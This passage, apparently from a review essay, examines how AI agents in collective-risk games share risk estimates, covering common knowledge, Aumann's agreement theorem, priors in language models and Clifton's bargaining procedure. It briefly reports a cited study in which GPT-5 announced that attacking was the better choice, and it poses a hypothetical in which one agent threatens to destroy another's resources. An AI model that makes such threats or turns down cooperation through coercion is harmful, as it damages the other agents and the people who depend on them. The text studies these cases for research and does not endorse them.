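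The gap can be wider when agents don't know whether the group needs them. *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) includes some examples in which a group of eight needs five contributors, so an agent's contribution is decisive only if exactly four of the other seven contribute. If those seven all contribute with the same probability, the chance of this is never more than about 29%. At the highest cost in those examples, 15% of the endowment, the risk multiplied by this chance exceeds the cost only if the risk is above 0.51, although all eight would come out ahead at any risk above 0.15 if they all contributed.

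Exaggerating the risk might even help the simulated learners a little. Training every agent at a risk of 0.5 when the true risk is 0.3 would, by the earlier calculation, raise success from 67% to about 77% and average remaining wealth from about 88% to about 90%.

However, agents that can reason about the designer may stop listening to it. Colo and Pommey (2026), in *Communication Failure*, model an expert who knows how much damage the agents' actions do, cares about everyone's welfare and sends a message that nobody can verify. Because each agent counts only the harm to itself while the expert counts the harm to all, the paper's equations imply that, with *n* identical agents, the expert would like each to act as if the damage were *n* times its true size.

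Suppose six agents know only that the damage is between 1 and 5 on some scale. Even if it is 1, the expert would like them to act as if it were 6, so the expert would report 5 whatever the true damage. The agents foresee this and ignore the report, even when the damage really is 5. Colo and Pommey find that communication breaks down when there are many agents, when each suffers little from the damage, and when the uncertainty is small to begin with.

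Their game has no target, but the same reasoning applies to the group that needs three payers. An adviser who wants the best for the group will raise the alarm whenever the risk is above 1/4. If the agents initially considered every risk from 0 to 1 equally likely, they correctly infer from an alarm that the risk is 0.625 on average, and three of them pay. If they already knew that the risk was at most 0.6, they infer an average of only 0.425 and refuse. In the standard game, by contrast, the adviser and the agents both want success at any risk above 1/2, so the adviser has no motive to exaggerate and the agents have no reason to doubt an honest figure.

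An agent cannot get away with lying about evidence that others can check. *Information disclosure and dynamic climate agreements* (Vosooghi and Caparrós, 2022) models the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, as a sender that cannot fabricate findings because others would detect and punish it. The panel can still withhold findings, and it sometimes has reason to, since true information can move countries further from the best outcome. But if countries know that the panel is perfectly informed, they can infer what it is withholding, so it ends up revealing everything.

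Honest alternatives seem better in most cases. At a true risk of 0.45, each of the three payers needs only 2 units in compensation to be as well off as if nobody paid, while each of the other three agents gains 18 from the group's success. A contract that moves 3 units from each non-payer to a payer leaves everyone better off and requires no false beliefs. A designer who wants more caution than expected payoffs justify would do better to change the agents' attitude to risk than their estimate of it. Huynh and colleagues calculate that an agent with a risk aversion of at least 0.85, on a scale where zero is risk-neutral, would choose to pay an equal share and reach the target even at a risk of 10%. In the model by Zhou and colleagues, such caution raises cooperation if agents can also learn the true risk cheaply. It still costs money when the danger is small, but cautious agents with accurate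 information stop paying when the danger disappears, while agents with a fixed, inflated estimate keep paying. That difference could matter a good deal in settings like the one Wang and colleagues model, where the risk falls as cooperation spreads.

### The conditions under which agreement helps

Once agents share a single estimate, success is possible in any of these games if that estimate is at least 1/2. The table gives the conditions for success before they share an estimate, and the true risk above which success leaves the group better off overall.

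| How agents can pay | Success is possible with separate estimates if | Success is worth its cost if the true risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal shares of 120 | the rounded ceilings add up to at least 120 | 1/2 |
| Equal shares of 120 only | every estimate is at least 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 20 or nothing, three payers needed | at least three estimates are at least 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 20 or nothing, five payers needed | at least five estimates are at least 1/2 | 5/12 |

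Agreeing on an estimate helps the group in two situations. In the first, success is worth its cost but impossible with the agents' separate estimates, and the shared estimate is at least 1/2. In the second, the agents would have paid for a success that isn't worth its cost, and the shared estimate is below 1/2. Agreement harms the group if it prevents a worthwhile success or brings about a wasteful one. Otherwise, it can only change how much each agent pays.

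These conditions assume that agents are risk-neutral, are equally exposed, know one another's estimates, and reach the target whenever an equilibrium allows it. The last assumption is strong, because contributing nothing remains an equilibrium at every estimate below 1.

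## Holding the same estimate and knowing that others hold it

An agent that doesn't know the others' estimates may refuse to contribute even though every member of its group, itself included, thinks disaster likely.

### Three grades of agreement

If six agents each put the risk at 0.8, they share an estimate, even if none of them knows what the others think. They have mutual knowledge that they share it if each agent also knows that the other five hold it. They have common knowledge if everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Lederman's dissertation, *Uncommon Knowledge*, numbers the levels in between. A group has level-2 mutual knowledge if everyone knows that everyone knows, level-3 if everyone knows that the group has level-2 knowledge, and so on.

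Agents that share an estimate may still fail to cooperate if they don't know that they share it. In one version of the game, each agent pays 20 units or nothing, and all six must pay to reach the target of 120. Suppose each agent is sure that the risk is 0.8 but believes that the others put it at 0.2. An agent with an estimate of 0.2 never pays, because it expects to keep 32 units by refusing and can keep at most 20 by paying. Each of the six therefore expects the group to fail whatever it does. Paying would leave it with 0.2 × 20 = 4 units on average, and refusing would leave it with 0.2 × 40 = 8. All six refuse, although they agree about the risk and could have kept 20 units each if they had all paid.

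Mutual knowledge, where each agent knows that the others also estimate 0.8, doesn't solve the problem. If each agent thinks that every other agent believes it is the only one with that estimate, it will expect the others to refuse for the reason just given, and it will refuse too. The same problem can recur at any higher level of knowledge about what others know.

What an agent needs is enough confidence that the others will pay. If it puts the risk at *p* and the chance that all the others will pay at *q*, paying is worthwhile when

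*q* > (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*.

The requirement is 25% at a risk of 0.8, 67% at 0.6 and 100% at 0.5. It is less strict than the simplified condition given at the start suggests, because in the standard game a disaster might have taken the wasted 20 units anyway. The formula also holds for two agents with 40 units each and a target of 40, the game used in the next two examples.

### The electronic mail game

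Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that agents can have many levels of mutual knowledge and still behave quite differently from agents with common knowledge. His argument also applies to the two-agent game. Suppose the risk is either 0.2 or 0.6, and only agent 1 learns which. If it is 0.6, agent 1's computer automatically sends agent 2 a message. Agent 2's computer confirms receipt, agent 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost. The initial probability that the risk is 0.2 is 51%, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*.

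1. If the risk is 0.2, agent 1 knows it and refuses to pay.
2. If agent 2 receives no message, it is 99% sure that the risk is 0.2, so it refuses.
3. Suppose agent 1 knows that the risk is 0.6 but receives no confirmation. Either its message went astray (a 1% chance) or the message arrived and the confirmation went astray (99% × 1% = 0.99%). The lost message is slightly likelier, and in that case agent 2 refuses. Agent 1 can therefore be at most 49.7% confident that agent 2 will pay. It needs 67%, so it refuses.
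4. Suppose agent 2 has received the first message but no reply to its confirmation. It faces the same odds about agent 1, and refuses.

The same argument applies to every further message, so neither agent ever contributes, even though they usually have dozens of levels of mutual knowledge that the risk is 0.6. On average, 99 messages get through before one is lost.

If the higher risk were 0.8, the argument would fail at step 3, because agent 1 would need only 25% confidence. The collapse therefore threatens cooperation mainly when the danger is moderate. In *Faulty Communication*, Morris (2000) found that the collapse can still occur among more than two players who meet publicly but never all together. Agents that share several overlapping chat channels, none of which includes everyone, could be in a similar position.

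### Small private errors

Cooperation can also unravel without any messages. van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, analysed what they called global games, in which each player observes the payoffs with a small private error. For games with two players and two choices each, they proved that as the errors shrink towards zero, the players must settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game, this is the equilibrium whose action a player would choose if it thought the other player equally likely to do either thing. (The "risk" in this term is about the other player's choice, not about a disaster.)

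Suppose our two agents initially consider every risk from 0 to 1 equally likely. Each then measures the actual risk with an error of up to 0.01 in either direction, and both get 0.60. If both pay, they keep 20 units each, and if both refuse, they expect to keep 16 each. Both can be certain that the risk is at least 0.59, so both know that cooperation is worthwhile.

They refuse anyway, if they reason far enough. An agent that measured less than 0.5 would certainly refuse. An agent that measured 0.505 would need to be 98% sure that the other would cooperate, but there is a 28% chance that the other measured less than 0.5, so it would refuse too. Agents slightly above 0.505 then have the same reason to refuse, and the level below which everyone refuses keeps rising. It stops rising when an agent exactly at that level needs to be only 50% sure that the other will cooperate. Setting the required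 confidence, (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*, equal to one half gives a risk of 2/3, so the agents at 0.60 refuse.

More accurate measurements don't help. With errors of up to 0.01, two agents that both measure 0.60 have exactly five levels of mutual knowledge that the risk is above one half. Smaller errors would give them more levels but never common knowledge, and the cutoff would stay at about 2/3.

Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, work through a similar example in which two players decide whether to invest. In their example, the return can also be high enough that a player would invest alone, so the same reasoning can start from high returns too, and only one equilibrium remains. In the collective-risk game, no risk below 1 makes it worthwhile to contribute alone. With small private errors, the agents can therefore still contribute when the risk is above 2/3, but they won't necessarily do so.

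Larger groups are more fragile if everyone must pay. An agent exactly at the cutoff can count on the others only if its own estimate is the lowest, and in a group of *n* the chance of that is 1/*n*. The cutoff then becomes *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 0.86 for six agents and 0.95 for twenty. Six perfect reasoners whose estimates all lie within a hair of 0.8 would refuse to pay, although each would gladly pay if 0.8 were common knowledge and it expected the same of the others. (This argument does not carry over to the game in which only three of six need to pay, because there a large number of other payers makes an agent's own payment unnecessary.)

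Real agents may not reason this far. In the two-agent example, showing that an agent at 0.60 should refuse takes about fifteen steps. Aaronson notes in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (2015) that people tend to lose track after three or four levels. Lederman reports that people who play the electronic mail game in experiments coordinate more often than the theory predicts, though less often than people with public information.

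Lederman also argues that coordination doesn't require common knowledge. If an angel truthfully told each of two generals, separately, that the other would attack, both could sensibly attack while knowing nothing about each other's minds. This seems right, and it is consistent with the condition for *q*, which depends only on what the others will do. But designers have no such source of information, and agents often have to predict what others will do from what they think the others believe.

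### How much common knowledge is enough

Ordinary communication is never perfectly reliable, so agents can rarely reach strict common knowledge. In *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, Monderer and Samet (1989) studied a weaker condition, common *p*-belief, which is called common *q*-belief here because *p* already stands for the risk of disaster. A group has common *q*-belief in a claim if everyone believes the claim with probability at least *q*, everyone believes with probability at least *q* that everyone does, and so on without end.

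The condition still covers infinitely many levels, but a single message can satisfy it. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) compares the endless confirmations with a system in which the informed player sends one message and gets no reply. In our example, agent 1 pays whenever it knows the risk is 0.6, because it is 99% sure that the message arrived. Agent 2 pays if it receives the message, since it knows that agent 1 will pay. When the risk is 0.6, they cooperate 99% of the time. With endless confirmations, they never have common *q*-belief that the risk is 0.6 for any *q* of one half or more, because an agent waiting for a reply always thinks it slightly more likely that its last message was lost than that the reply was.

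More generally, suppose a game has finitely many choices and an equilibrium that each player would do strictly worse by departing from when the payoffs are common knowledge. That equilibrium survives if the players have only common *q*-belief about the payoffs, for some *q* below 1. This does not extend to games with a continuous range of choices. In another example from the 1996 paper, two people want to meet at one end of a street in dry weather and at the other end in wet weather, and may choose any point in between. If one of them has a weather forecast that is even slightly unreliable, they can only sustain an arrangement that ignores the weather. Agents may therefore find it easier to coordinate on contributing either 20 units or nothing than on contributing an amount that rises smoothly with the estimated risk.

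### Announcing the figure

The practical remedy is to announce the estimate where all the agents can see it and can see that the others see it. A public announcement can matter even if everyone already knows its content. Aaronson explains this with a puzzle about a hundred children who all have muddy foreheads and can see every forehead but their own. Each child already knows that somebody is muddy, but a teacher has to say so aloud before the children can begin the reasoning by which they all eventually work out that they are muddy themselves.

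For AI agents, one broadcast to the whole group should work better than a series of private messages and confirmations of receipt. If a broadcast isn't possible, a central sender can write to each agent directly. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* shows that a mediator who informs both players in the same way can restore coordination, provided that messages seldom fail. Public messages may also be preferable when the agents might distrust the sender. *Going Public* (2026) studies a principal who runs a test and reports to agents who then vote. For any given test, public messages can achieve every outcome that private ones can, and they may add credibility.

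If all the agents adopt the published estimate, it can become common knowledge, and an estimate of 0.6 can again support cooperation. If they also rely on private evidence, the result depends on how precise each source is. Morris and Shin (2000) find that there is again more than one equilibrium when the public signal is precise enough relative to the private ones. Even a less precise public signal affects behaviour more than its value as evidence would justify, because each player also uses it to predict what the others will do. Publishing an estimate therefore makes its errors matter more. An estimate that is too low may discourage even agents with good evidence of their own from cooperating, because they expect it to discourage the others.

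Common knowledge of the risk also doesn't give agents common knowledge of how each will respond to it. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) proves, for a simple problem in which two agents must agree on a value, that one agent's choice can become common knowledge only if its strategy is already common knowledge. In the collective-risk game, agents that all see a published risk of 0.6 may still be unsure whether one of them prefers to gamble.

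### Learning agents and shared rewards

Engineers have built common knowledge into learning agents in several ways. The simplest is to give all the agents the same observations. Another is to have them keep a public belief, a probability distribution that every agent can calculate from the observations they all share. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2019) used a public belief for Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own.

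In *Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning*, Schroeder de Witt, Foerster and colleagues (2019) had agents work out which observations they shared, for example because they could see each other. A controller that used only this common knowledge either chose a joint action for a group or left the choice to smaller groups or single agents. Each agent ran its own copy of the controller with the same random numbers, so the agents could choose the same joint action without sending messages.

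In both systems, all agents receive the same reward, so none can gain by free-riding, unlike in a collective-risk dilemma. Morris and Shin (1996) show that coordination needs much less common knowledge when players have the same objective.

Suppose the risk in the two-agent game is 0.6 and each agent cares about their combined savings. If both pay, they keep 40 units together. If both refuse, they expect 32, and if only one pays, they expect 24. An agent then needs only 33% confidence that the other will pay, whereas a self-interested agent needs 67%. In the electronic mail game, an agent waiting for a confirmation has almost 50% confidence, so cooperation can survive. When agents' estimates contain small private errors, shared rewards lower the risk above which agents pay from 2/3 to 1/2 for two agents, and from 0.86 to 1/2 for six. Shared rewards therefore remove the main obstacle that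 common knowledge would have to overcome, so success with these methods in cooperative games is weak evidence that they would work in a dilemma. The independent learners in Merhej and colleagues' simulations could not use these methods because they do not model other agents.

### Tests with language models

Language models can read a statement about who knows what, but many use it poorly. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) gave each language-model player a profession. They then showed pairs of players four words and told them to pick the same one without communicating. Two of the words each suited one player's profession, a third was loosely related to both professions, and the fourth was a common word related to neither. The instructions made it common knowledge whether each player knew the other's profession.

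The best choice depended on which players knew the other's profession. If only one did, both should have picked the word that suited the less informed player. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the 14 models, did this nearly every time, while most of the others did it in about 20–30% of games. If neither player knew the other's profession, both should have picked the unrelated word. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled with this unless prompted to think about what the other player knew. The models usually erred by picking a word that suited their own profession, and they often treated private knowledge as if both players had it.

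An agent making this mistake might read "the risk is 0.8" in its own prompt and assume that the others have read it too. If they have, the mistake could help the group, because the agent would avoid the doubts that make better reasoners refuse to contribute. If they haven't, the agent may waste its contribution.

A shared message log lets agents check whether others hold the same estimate, but public messages can also make it common knowledge that an agent will not cooperate. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), language-model agents could attack each other or wait. A public channel reduced war overall, and some agents used it to propose rules against surprise attacks. But in one game, GPT-5 answered a cooperative proposal by announcing that attacking was the better choice whatever the other side did.

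Agents may also know a good deal about one another because they are copies of the same model. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), which covers about 53,000 games, found that models could make some use of this knowledge, but only when they had to act alike to succeed. When they had to choose different actions, the knowledge could hurt them by pushing both towards the same choice. Knowing that they are identical could therefore help six agents when all of them must pay 20 units, but it gives them no way to decide which three should pay when three are enough.

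## Common priors and the agreement theorems

A published estimate becomes a shared one only if the agents adopt it, and an agent with its own evidence may have good reason to keep a different figure. Agents could also reach a shared estimate by starting from a common prior, a single probability distribution that each holds before receiving separate evidence. Any later differences between their estimates then come from evidence alone. Under strict conditions, those differences disappear once the agents tell each other their estimates.

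### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people must give an event the same probability if three conditions hold.

1. They have a common prior.
2. They update it by Bayes' rule. In this setting, an agent that learns something discards the possibilities it can now rule out and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged.
3. Their current estimates are common knowledge.

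The two people may have seen entirely different evidence, and neither needs to know what the other has seen.

The proof starts with the set of all ways the world could be that are consistent with what the two agents commonly know. Agent 1 would hold its current estimate in every case in this set, because otherwise the estimate would not be common knowledge. The probability of the event given the whole set is an average of agent 1's estimates across it, so it equals that estimate. By the same argument, it equals agent 2's estimate. Because the agents have a common prior, they assign the event the same probability given the set, so their estimates must be equal.

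Without a common prior, the last step fails. Two agents with priors of 0.3 and 0.8 and no further evidence can know each other's estimates exactly and still never agree. Even with a common prior, the estimate they agree on may be wrong.

### Announcing estimates in turn

Aumann's proof does not explain how the estimates become common knowledge. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) showed in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that two agents with a common prior can make them common knowledge by taking turns announcing their current estimates and revising them after each announcement. If each agent's evidence has finitely many possible values, the agents always end up agreeing.

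Suppose nine scenarios, numbered 1 to 9, are equally likely at the start. If the group misses its target, disaster follows in all of them except 3, 4 and 5. Agent 1 learns from its evidence whether the scenario is in 1–3 or 4–9, and Agent 2 learns whether it is in 1–5 or 6–9. Each agent knows what kind of evidence the other has, but not what the other learned from it. The true scenario is 1.

1. Agent 1 announces 2/3, because disaster follows in two of the three scenarios it considers possible. It would also have announced 2/3 if its evidence had pointed to 4–9, where disaster follows in four of the six. Agent 2 therefore learns nothing.
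2. Agent 2 announces 0.4, or two in five. If its evidence had pointed to 6–9 it would have announced 1, so anyone listening can rule those scenarios out. Agent 1 already had.
3. Agent 1 announces 2/3 again, and this time the figure is informative. If its evidence had pointed to 4–9, it would by now have narrowed the scenarios down to 4 and 5, which are both harmless, and announced 0.
4. Agent 2 concludes that the scenario is 1, 2 or 3, and announces 2/3.

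Agent 2 started below one half, so in the standard game it would have refused to pay an equal share even if it were pivotal. It ends above one half because it heard the same number twice. The final figure of 2/3 is what both agents would have calculated if they had shown each other their evidence, rather than the midpoint of their opening estimates, which is 0.53. The conversation would have gone differently in other scenarios.

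| True scenario | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | 2/3 | 0.4 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2/3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 6, 7, 8 or 9 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, recall from their earlier work that two rational agents may repeat two conflicting estimates any number of times before suddenly agreeing. They then prove that any finite exchange of estimates could open a perfectly rational conversation, unless one agent announces 0 or 1 and the other does not immediately accept it. In one example, both agents announce 1/4 twice and then jump to 3/4. An engineer reading a log of estimates therefore can't tell from the numbers alone whether the agents are reasoning well, and a program that ends the conversation as soon as the estimates match may end it too early.

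Agents may also agree on an estimate that leaves some of their evidence unused. *Review: We Can't Disagree Forever*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of two people who each secretly roll a fair die and estimate the chance that the numbers match. Both say one in six whatever they rolled, so sharing their estimates reveals nothing about the rolls, even though the two rolls together would show whether the numbers match. If a match meant disaster, both would still put the risk at one in six and refuse to contribute, even when the numbers matched and disaster was certain.

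Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that such cases are rare, in the sense that almost any small change to the probabilities removes them. In the post's second example, the dice are slightly loaded, so the faces have chances between 16.4% and 17.0%, and each person's estimate now reveals what they rolled. This works only if they announce estimates to a tenth of a percent. If they rounded to whole percentages, most of the faces would give the same 17%, so the result is less reassuring for agents that round their estimates.

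Even agents with identical estimates can gain from talking. Suppose two agents initially put the chance that the danger is real at 1 in 12, and each then receives an independent warning that is nine times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Each now puts the risk at 0.45 and would refuse to contribute. When they share these figures, each can infer that the other also received a warning, and both raise their estimate to 0.88. Averaging their estimates would have left them at 0.45.

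All of this depends on the listener working out what the speaker must have seen. An agent that cannot do that, or that treats the other's estimate as an opening bid in a negotiation, is not following the procedure, so the theorem does not guarantee that it will reach agreement. Such an agent would do better to ask for the other's evidence.

### How long agreement takes

A conversation that always ends may still take too long to be useful. Aaronson (2004), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, asked how many messages two agents need if they only have to agree approximately. Their estimates must differ by no more than ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Aaronson proved that taking turns achieves this within

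1 ÷ (δε²) messages.

With both tolerances at 0.05, that is 8,000 messages. The number does not depend on how much evidence the agents have, even though exchanging the evidence itself could take far longer.

The number of messages is limited because an estimate must stay between 0 and 1. As long as a gap of more than ε remains likely, the announcements keep shifting the agents' estimates by roughly ε, with no overall tendency up or down. A quantity that wanders between 0 and 1 in steps of ε usually reaches one end after about 1/ε² steps. Instead of exact figures, the agents can send just "high", "medium" or "low", measured against what an outsider who had heard the whole conversation would estimate, although the guaranteed limit on the number of messages is then about 3,000 times larger.

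Aaronson concluded that the length of the conversation is not a major barrier to agreement, so the main doubt is again whether the agents share a prior. The agents must also be honest, know how each other's estimates depend on the evidence each has, and be able to do the calculations. Aaronson gives a method for agents with limited computing power but calls it impractical. The computation it requires grows exponentially with 1 ÷ (δ³ε⁶), and that expression equals 512 billion when both tolerances are 0.05.

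Much of this effort goes into making the agreement reflect the evidence. Aaronson points out that two agents would agree without exchanging any messages if they both ignored everything they knew and gave a probability of one half.

### Agents with different priors

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) drops the assumption of a common prior. The paper is about whether people and AI systems can agree on what the systems should value, but the mathematics applies to any quantity between 0 and 1, including a risk estimate. In its model, *N* agents estimate answers to *M* questions, each about a world that could be in any of *D* states. The agents agree on a question if all their estimates lie within ε of each other with probability above 1 − δ.

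Nayebi measures the distance between two priors as the smallest total change that would make them the same. When each agent has a single prior, this is the sum of the differences between the probabilities they give to each state. If one agent gives disaster a probability of 0.3 and another gives it 0.8, the distance is 0.5 for "disaster" plus 0.5 for "no disaster", or 1. The distance is 0 for identical priors and can't exceed 2.

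The algorithm handles each question in two stages. In the first, the agents broadcast their estimates and rule out states, much as in the nine-scenario example. After every round, they check whether any single prior could have produced all their current beliefs, and they continue until they find one. In the second stage, they adopt that prior and proceed as Aaronson's agents would. The first stage takes on the order of *N*²*D* messages, roughly because each of the *N* agents can rule out states at most *D* times, and each such step may take about *N* messages.

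The paper gives two main limits on how much communication this takes. For some questions and priors, no method can succeed with less than the order of

*M* *N*² log(1/ε) bits.

Nayebi's algorithm always succeeds, according to the paper, within the order of

*M* *N*² *D* + *M*³ *N*⁷ ÷ (ε²δ²) messages.

For six agents, one question and tolerances of 0.05, the first formula gives about 156 bits, or some twenty characters of text. The second gives about 45 billion messages, plus 36 for every possible state of the world. These figures omit the formulas' unknown constants. A world described by 31 yes-or-no facts has about two billion states, which makes the per-state term (the one with *D*) larger than the 45 billion.

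Part of the gap seems to come from a discrepancy between Aaronson's result for more than two agents, which divides by δ, and Nayebi's citation of it, which divides by δ squared. The table shows how much difference this makes, again with constants omitted.

| Limit for six agents and one question | Common prior at the start | How messages travel | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nayebi, minimum in the worst case | No | Any way | 156 bits |
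| Aaronson, maximum | Yes | Everyone can message everyone | 1.7 million messages |
| Aaronson, maximum | Yes | Around a ring | 62 million messages |
| Nayebi, maximum | No | Around a ring | 45 billion messages + 36*D* |

None of these numbers is an estimate of how long real agents would talk. The minimum applies to the hardest cases, and agents that already agree need no messages. The maximum guarantees only that the algorithm won't take longer, so a huge maximum doesn't show that agreement is slow. In a June 2026 talk, Nayebi concluded that designers should avoid whatever is inefficient even for ideal agents. This is sensible, but only a minimum can show that something is inefficient.

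Nayebi's main warning is that the minimum grows with the number of questions, so nobody should expect to align AI systems with every human value at once. A single risk estimate is about as far from that problem as one can get. A further result is more relevant here. For methods that build a common prior first, in a particular way, and in which no single bit changes anyone's beliefs by more than a fixed factor, the worst-case minimum is of the order of

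*M* *N*² (*D*ν + log(1/ε)) bits,

where ν is the distance between the priors. With ν = 1, six agents need about 36,000 bits if the world has a thousand possible states and 36 billion if it has a billion. Designers who want agreement about a risk therefore have good reason to pose the question in terms of a few broad possibilities.

The guarantee that agents with different priors will agree is somewhat doubtful, though. One step of the proof is that if agents still disagree, one of them will soon receive a message that surprises it and lets it rule something out. This is true when the agents share a prior, but agents with different priors can disagree without any surprise. The two agents with priors of 0.3 and 0.8 and no private evidence are an example. The listener learns something about the speaker from each announcement, but nothing about the danger. Neither agent can rule out a state,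 and no single prior fits both of them, so it is hard to see how any number of messages could bring them to agree. Agents whose estimates differ only because their designers trained them differently are in much the same position.

The computation required rises steeply for agents that can't calculate like ideal reasoners. Nayebi considers two agents that already have a common prior, answer a single question and have tolerances of one half, which is hardly agreement at all. If their conversation must also be reasonably hard to distinguish from one between perfect Bayesians, the formula gives a number of basic operations far larger than the number of atoms in the universe. This is again a maximum for one method, and agents that don't have to imitate perfect Bayesians could settle on a figure much sooner.

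### What could justify a common prior

If agents can't be relied on to remove differences between their priors by talking, the case for this route depends on whether they start with a common prior, or ought to. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls the assumption of a common prior controversial, although economists use it constantly.

The usual defence of common priors is that rational agents with the same information should have the same beliefs. Any differences in belief must then come from differences in information, so if we imagine taking all the information away, the agents are left with a common prior. *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson, 2006) attributes this argument to a later paper by Aumann and names Morris and Gul among those the argument did not persuade.

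Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accept that tastes differ between people but not that probabilities do. The standard theory of rational choice derives both from each person's own choices, since anyone who chooses consistently acts as if they had some set of values and some set of probabilities. It doesn't require one person's probabilities to match another's. Rationality in this sense rules out incoherent beliefs about a disaster, but it allows an agent to start with a probability of 0.3 or 0.8 that the disaster will happen.

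Common priors can also be defended by considering where priors come from. Aaronson asks what made two people's priors differ. If it was their upbringing, they had the same prior before that and have had different experiences since. If it was their genes, they might wonder why they should trust an opinion they would not hold with different genes. Hanson turns this idea into a theorem. An agent that keeps an unusual prior must believe that its prior would have been different only if the facts had been different, while other agents' priors vary for reasons unrelated to the facts. Agents that agree closely enough about how they got their priors can't all believe this about themselves, so they must have the same prior.

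This argument may apply better to AI agents than to people, because engineers can often trace how an agent came to be the way it is. Suppose two agents differ only because training began from different random numbers. An agent that understood this would have no reason to prefer its own estimate to the other's. The simulated learners described earlier are an even clearer case, since the program was designed to expose half of them to too few disasters. But they could not have used the argument, because they have no way to represent where their habits came from. Even an agent that accepts the argument learns only that it should share a prior with the others, not which prior to adopt.

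A common prior in Aumann's sense also has to include how to interpret every possible piece of evidence, as well as the starting risk. Suppose two agents both begin at 0.5 and then observe three near misses. One thinks each near miss is twice as likely if the danger is real, while the other thinks it is half as likely, because near misses show that the safeguards work. The first agent's estimate rises to 0.89 and the second's falls to 0.11. They did not have a common prior, so giving all agents the same initial probability of disaster is much less than the theorem requires.

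Without a common prior, agreement is no longer guaranteed, but theorists can still draw some conclusions. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* argues against the idea that "anything can happen" once the assumption is dropped.

### Whether language models have one

Konigsberg's undated draft *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?* argues that a large language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, play the role of its prior. Most of these models learn from much the same public text, but training data only partly determines the weights. Two models trained on identical text can end up with different weights because of different designs, random starting points or later fine-tuning. By this standard, only copies of the same model have a common prior.

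Konigsberg adds that language models don't update as Bayesians do. A Bayesian agent must give consistent answers to "is this true?" and "is the opposite false?", but a language model may give contradictory answers when someone rephrases a question.

The paper's main argument is that the theorem fails for language models because they have no beliefs. A model that writes "the probability of disaster is 70%" has produced a likely continuation of its prompt, which isn't the same as believing that disaster has a probability of 0.7. The models also have no private evidence. If two copies receive the same prompt and give different answers, the difference comes from random sampling. If two different models disagree, the difference comes from training, which made them into different functions, so neither model's answer gives the other any evidence about the world. Konigsberg calls this "pseudo-disagreement"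 and thinks it undermines methods that treat debate or consensus among models as evidence.

One objection is that researchers have found patterns inside language models that track whether statements are true. Konigsberg replies that a thermometer tracks temperature without believing anything, and that a model's output may not accurately reflect what happens inside it.

Aumann's theorem doesn't seem to require that a system's announced figures be beliefs. If the figures always matched what Bayes' rule would give from some prior, the proof would hold for them, whatever we called them. The inconsistency is a more serious problem than the point about beliefs, because it means that no prior would give those figures under Bayes' rule.

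The point about evidence holds for two copies with the same prompt, but it is too sweeping because agents at work often have different prompts. One may have read an incident report or queried a sensor that the other has not, and that is private evidence in Aumann's sense. Different training can carry evidence too. If one model's training text includes a recent series of accidents and another's stops before them, their disagreement about the danger partly reflects evidence about the world. But an agent can't easily tell how much of another's figure reflects evidence and how much is an accident of training, and the inference behind the announcements in the nine-scenario example depends on knowing that.

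Copies of one model that have seen different evidence come closest to the agents in the theorem. They have the same weights, and each can in principle work out how it would have answered with another copy's evidence. But if training has made the model too optimistic about some danger, all its copies share that error, and their agreement is not evidence that they are right. Konigsberg makes a similar point about agreement between models with overlapping training.

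### Agreeing on a model before bargaining

Agents that don't have a common prior might still agree to act as if they did. *Collaborative game specification* (Clifton, 2021) proposes this for AI systems that bargain with each other. Agents from different developers may use different models of their situation, and the mismatch can lead to conflict that both sides would have preferred to avoid. Clifton calls this the prior selection problem.

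For example, suppose one agent can bind itself to destroy another agent's 100 units unless the other hands over 30. The target will pay only if it thinks the threat is more than 30% likely to be real. The threatener believes that the target puts this chance at 50%, so it binds itself and expects to collect. But the target puts it at 20% and refuses, and the threatener destroys all 100 units. With a common prior, the threatener would have known that the target would refuse, so it would have had no reason to bind itself.

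In Clifton's procedure, each agent begins with a private model of the game, which may be explicit or may have to be extracted from a trained system. Each reports a model to the other, not necessarily truthfully, and then decides whether to accept the other's report. If both accept, they combine the reports into one game, for example by averaging, and play a solution to it that they agreed on in advance. If either refuses, both do what they would have done anyway.

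Clifton illustrates this with a noisy version of Chicken, a two-player game in which each player wants the other to give way and the worst outcome is that neither does. Both agents see slightly distorted payoffs, and by default each plays the equilibrium with the highest total payoff by its own figures. Because the distortions differ, a quarter of the time each concludes that the other should give way, and they collide. If they first average their reported payoffs, they both use the same figures and can't collide this way.

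The weakness is that an agent gains by biasing its report in its own favour. Clifton proposes that an agent refuse to go ahead if the other's report differs too much from its own model, because a large difference is a sign of distortion. This limits how much an agent can safely exaggerate, but it also means that the agents will sometimes fail to agree on a model. They are most likely to fail when their honest models differ most, which is when they most need a common one.

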